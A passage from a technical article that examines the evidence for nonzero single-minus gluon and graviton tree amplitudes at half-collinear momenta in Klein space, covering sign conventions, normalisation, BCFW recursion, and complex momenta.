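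No check in the February paper can distinguish between those two. Reversing every iε replaces i with −i throughout the recursion and multiplies the stripped amplitude by (−1)^(n−3). The soft factor also changes sign, so the soft theorem still holds. The colour identities still hold too. If −iε were the right choice, the decay formula would have the wrong sign for every even n, but its zeros and absolute values would still be right.

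A prescription that singled out a direction of time could change the amplitude more, because α could then differ between propagators. At the four-gluon point with slopes 3, 2 and 0, each of the two diagrams contributes ½. If α were 1 for one diagram and −1 for the other, the amplitude would be 0 instead of 1.

### The frame and the factor in equation (15)

Outside the special frame, Guevara and colleagues write the complete amplitude as the product of

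- i^(2−n) ⟨r1⟩^(n+1) / (⟨r2⟩⟨r3⟩ ⋯ ⟨rn⟩), where r is an arbitrary reference spinor;
- the delta functions δ(⟨12⟩) ⋯ δ(⟨1n⟩) and δ²(Σ_i ⟨ri⟩ λ̃_i);
- the stripped amplitude A_1...n.

Two requirements fix the powers in the first factor. First, the amplitude can't depend on r. Multiplying r by a number a multiplies the fraction by a² and divides the last delta function by a², so the two changes cancel. Second, multiplying λ_1 by t and dividing λ̃_1 by t leaves the momentum of gluon 1 unchanged but must multiply the amplitude by t², because gluon 1 has minus helicity. The fraction contributes t^(n+1), and the n − 1 delta functions that contain λ_1 contribute 1/|t|^(n−1), which together give t² up to a sign.

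This leaves only the constant and the signs open. Brandhuber and colleagues test the constant at n = 3 by rewriting the known three-gluon amplitude in this form. They split its four-dimensional delta function into δ(⟨12⟩), δ(⟨23⟩) and a two-dimensional remainder. This produces a factor of 1/|[23]|, which turns a bracket into a sign. The result has the expected constant, i^(−1), and a stripped amplitude of sg_23 in the special frame. A three-gluon diagram has no internal line, so this match doesn't test the iε prescription. For larger n, the soft theorem fixes the constant.

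Brandhuber and colleagues also derive the powers of ⟨ri⟩ from the Grassmannian integral, a formula physicists use to generate ordinary tree amplitudes. The integral gives all the delta functions and powers in the supersymmetric version of equation (15), but not the stripped amplitude. This is good evidence for the factor, since the integral is much older than the gluon paper.

The signs in equation (15) need correcting. For three gluons in the special frame, reversing the signs of both of gluon 2's spinors leaves its momentum unchanged, so the amplitude must stay the same too. But ⟨r2⟩ changes sign, so the fraction in equation (15) does too. Guevara and colleagues suggest in a footnote that, outside the special frame, sg_ij should mean the sign of [ij]⟨ir⟩⟨jr⟩. The reversal doesn't affect that sign, so the right-hand side of the equation changes sign while the left-hand side doesn't.

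For general n, the spinors can be written as λ_i = c_i λ, with a common spinor λ. Brandhuber and colleagues find that the leftover sign is the sign of c_1^n × c_1 c_2 ⋯ c_n, and they remove it by using absolute values in the factor outside the stripped amplitude. In the special frame every c_i is 1, so the correction does not change the decay formula or either check. The sign is also the same for every colour order, so it would cancel from the identities and from any squared amplitude.

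Ignoring the frame altogether is a more serious mistake. At the point with slopes 3, 2 and 0, the brackets [12] and [13] are 4 and 1, so sg_1,23 is +1. Reversing gluon 2's spinors changes [12] to −4, which makes the sum negative. Putting these unweighted brackets into the decay formula gives an amplitude of 0, when its absolute value should be 1. Anyone who tests the formula with randomly chosen spinors has to rescale them to λ_i = (1, z_i) first.

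### Symmetry and gravity

Brandhuber and colleagues prove that their supersymmetric amplitudes have a hidden symmetry called dual conformal covariance. They used Claude Opus 4.6 Extended for most of the calculations and confirmed all of them.

The symmetry acts on the dual momenta x_i, the corners of the momentum polygon, with p_i = x_i − x_{i+1}. An inversion replaces each x_i with x_i/x_i² and should multiply the amplitude by x_1² x_2² ⋯ x_n². The delta functions and the other known factors already supply this whole factor, so the stripped amplitude must stay the same. It does, because the inversion divides the argument of each sign function by the squares of three dual momenta, and a suitable choice of origin makes all these squares positive. If some were negative, the inversion would turn +iε into −iε in some propagators, and one term of A_1234 could change sign while the other did not.

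This proof is a weak test of the decay formula. The symmetry leaves each sign unchanged individually, so any function of the same signs would pass, including one with a wrong value in some chamber. The symmetry does restrict which brackets can appear. The wrong formula W contains sg_31, and for n ≥ 4 the sides of gluons 3 and 1 don't share a corner of the polygon, so the proof doesn't cover W.

The gravitational version, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*, uses the same +iε, delta-function normalisation and three-step proof as the gluon paper, so its recursion check repeats the gluon check and shares its assumptions. Its separate construction from soft limits relies on a symmetry of gravity called Lw_1+∞ and gives a product of n − 2 soft factors, each of the form ½ Σ_j |[aj]|. The paper assumes that the soft theorems of this symmetry apply to single-minus amplitudes. The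 product agrees with the recursion result, and this agreement supports the graviton formula but doesn't test the gluon formula.

A more direct link comes from the light-cone paper, which builds the four-graviton amplitude from two gluon amplitudes. Without the coupling constant, the relation is

M_1234 = [12][34] A_1234 + [13][24] A_1324.

At the point with slopes 3, 2 and 0, A_1234 is 1 and A_1324 is 0, so the right-hand side is 4 × 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 × 0 = 8. The graviton paper's own formula is

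M_1234 = ½ (|[12][34]| + |[13][24]| + |[14][23]|),

which gives ½ (8 + 3 + 5) = 8. The two formulas agree for all half-collinear momenta, so the four-gluon and four-graviton results are at least consistent with each other.

Noah Miller accepts the new result without recalculating it in his August 2026 review, *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory*. His table of amplitudes lists single-minus trees as zero except for three particles, but a footnote adds that these amplitudes are distributions and not identically zero. In the main text, he derives the standard zero result from the Berends-Giele currents and then notes the half-collinear exception. He also treats the three-gluon amplitude as a special case of the half-collinear ones. The review grew out of notes for a paper he is writing with Guevara, so it isn't an independent assessment.

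| Source | Recalculated or newly derived | Taken from the gluon paper |
|---|---|---|
| *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories* | three and four gluons, one five-gluon diagram | stripped amplitude for general n |
| Brandhuber and colleagues | three-gluon match, sign in general frames, dual conformal covariance | stripped amplitude for n ≥ 4 |
| *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* | graviton recursion, symmetry derivation | method of proof |
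| *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* | textbook zero at generic momenta | existence of the nonzero amplitudes |

None of these papers recalculates the decay formula for general n. Many of their results contain the stripped amplitude as a factor, so an error in the amplitude would carry over to those results.

### Why BCFW recursion misses these amplitudes

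BCFW recursion is the obvious candidate for a separate check, since it builds tree amplitudes without Feynman diagrams. It shifts the spinors of two gluons by a complex parameter w, for example

λ_1 → λ_1 + w λ_2 and λ̃_2 → λ̃_2 − w λ̃_1.

The total momentum doesn't change. For momenta in general position, the P² of each affected internal line is linear in w and is zero at one value of w. The amplitude has a pole there, and its residue is a product of two smaller amplitudes. Adding up the residues reconstructs the amplitude at w = 0.

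The half-collinear regime has no such separate poles, because λ_1 + w λ_2 is still proportional to all the other λ's. Brandhuber and colleagues point out that the method also drops the iε from the start, so it can only reconstruct the rational part of an amplitude. A computer program based on BCFW will correctly return zero for single-minus amplitudes at generic momenta, and this result is not evidence against the decay formula.

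### Do the amplitudes exist for complex momenta?

The decay formula uses signs, which only real numbers have, so it can't simply carry over to complex momenta. Guevara and colleagues still expect single-minus amplitudes to exist there. The light-cone paper also lists complex momenta among the settings where the amplitudes are nonzero, but its calculations use real delta functions and signs.

Brandhuber and colleagues disagree because, for complex momenta, physicists treat tree amplitudes as meromorphic functions, which are smooth apart from poles. The propagator is then just 1/p², and its delta-function term appears only when the momenta are restricted to real values. As a meromorphic function, the single-minus amplitude is zero, so in their view the textbook statement "holds literally in complex kinematics".

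The two groups may be describing different objects. Complex analysis has its own kind of delta function, and Brandhuber and colleagues suggest that using it would make every sign a fixed +1 or −1. The stripped amplitude would then have the same value, either 1, 0 or −1, for all half-collinear momenta. They don't work out that value for general n.

For four gluons, U(1) decoupling requires the constant to be zero. Relabelling gluons 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 4 and 2 turns A_1234 into A_1342, and doing it again gives A_1423. This relabelling leaves the delta functions unchanged, so a constant stripped amplitude would have the same value for all three orders, and U(1) decoupling requires those three values to add up to zero. If Brandhuber and colleagues are right about the signs, a nonzero complex amplitude beyond the three-gluon one could appear only with five or more gluons.

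None of this affects the decay formula in Klein space, where the brackets are real. It matters for possible applications because physicists usually use complex momenta to get from Klein space back to ordinary spacetime.

### A measure-zero set in an unphysical spacetime

One objection to the result is that it concerns an infinitely thin set of momenta in a spacetime that doesn't exist. Brandhuber and colleagues agree, and state that the amplitudes don't contribute to cross sections, the quantities that colliders measure. Even in Klein space, the usual rule that a squared amplitude gives a probability would be hard to apply, because the square of a delta function has no definite value. An ordinary amplitude contains four delta functions, all from momentum conservation, but this one contains n + 1.

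The objection doesn't make the formula wrong. A distribution supported on a thin set is a well-defined mathematical object. The charge density of a point charge, for example, is zero everywhere except at one point but still integrates to a definite charge. The decay formula gives the coefficient of such a distribution, and whether that coefficient is correct doesn't depend on whether the momenta can occur in nature. Klein space affects correctness only through the choice between +iε and −iε, because it has no physical time order to decide the sign.

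The comparison with the three-gluon amplitude, which is equally unphysical, gives only limited support for the result's significance. The three-gluon amplitude is important because BCFW recursion uses it, but the recursion can't use the single-minus amplitudes with four or more gluons. Nobody has yet found a similar construction that does, and Guevara and colleagues write that the role of these amplitudes in the full theory "remains to be understood".

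The delta-function terms may also matter for loop amplitudes. Miller's review uses the vanishing of single-minus trees to explain why one-loop amplitudes with only plus-helicity gluons are simple rational functions. That explanation still works at generic momenta, because single-minus trees are nonzero only when some of the external gluons have proportional λ's. Brandhuber and colleagues ask whether the delta-function terms affect these one-loop amplitudes in some other way.

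Guevara and colleagues suggest a more specific use in self-dual Yang-Mills theory. The tree amplitudes of a theory are supposed to contain the same information as its classical solutions. Self-dual Yang-Mills theory has a rich set of classical solutions, but physicists thought its tree amplitudes were zero for more than three gluons, which seems too little to describe those solutions. The single-minus amplitudes could supply the missing information, but the paper doesn't reconstruct any classical solution from them.
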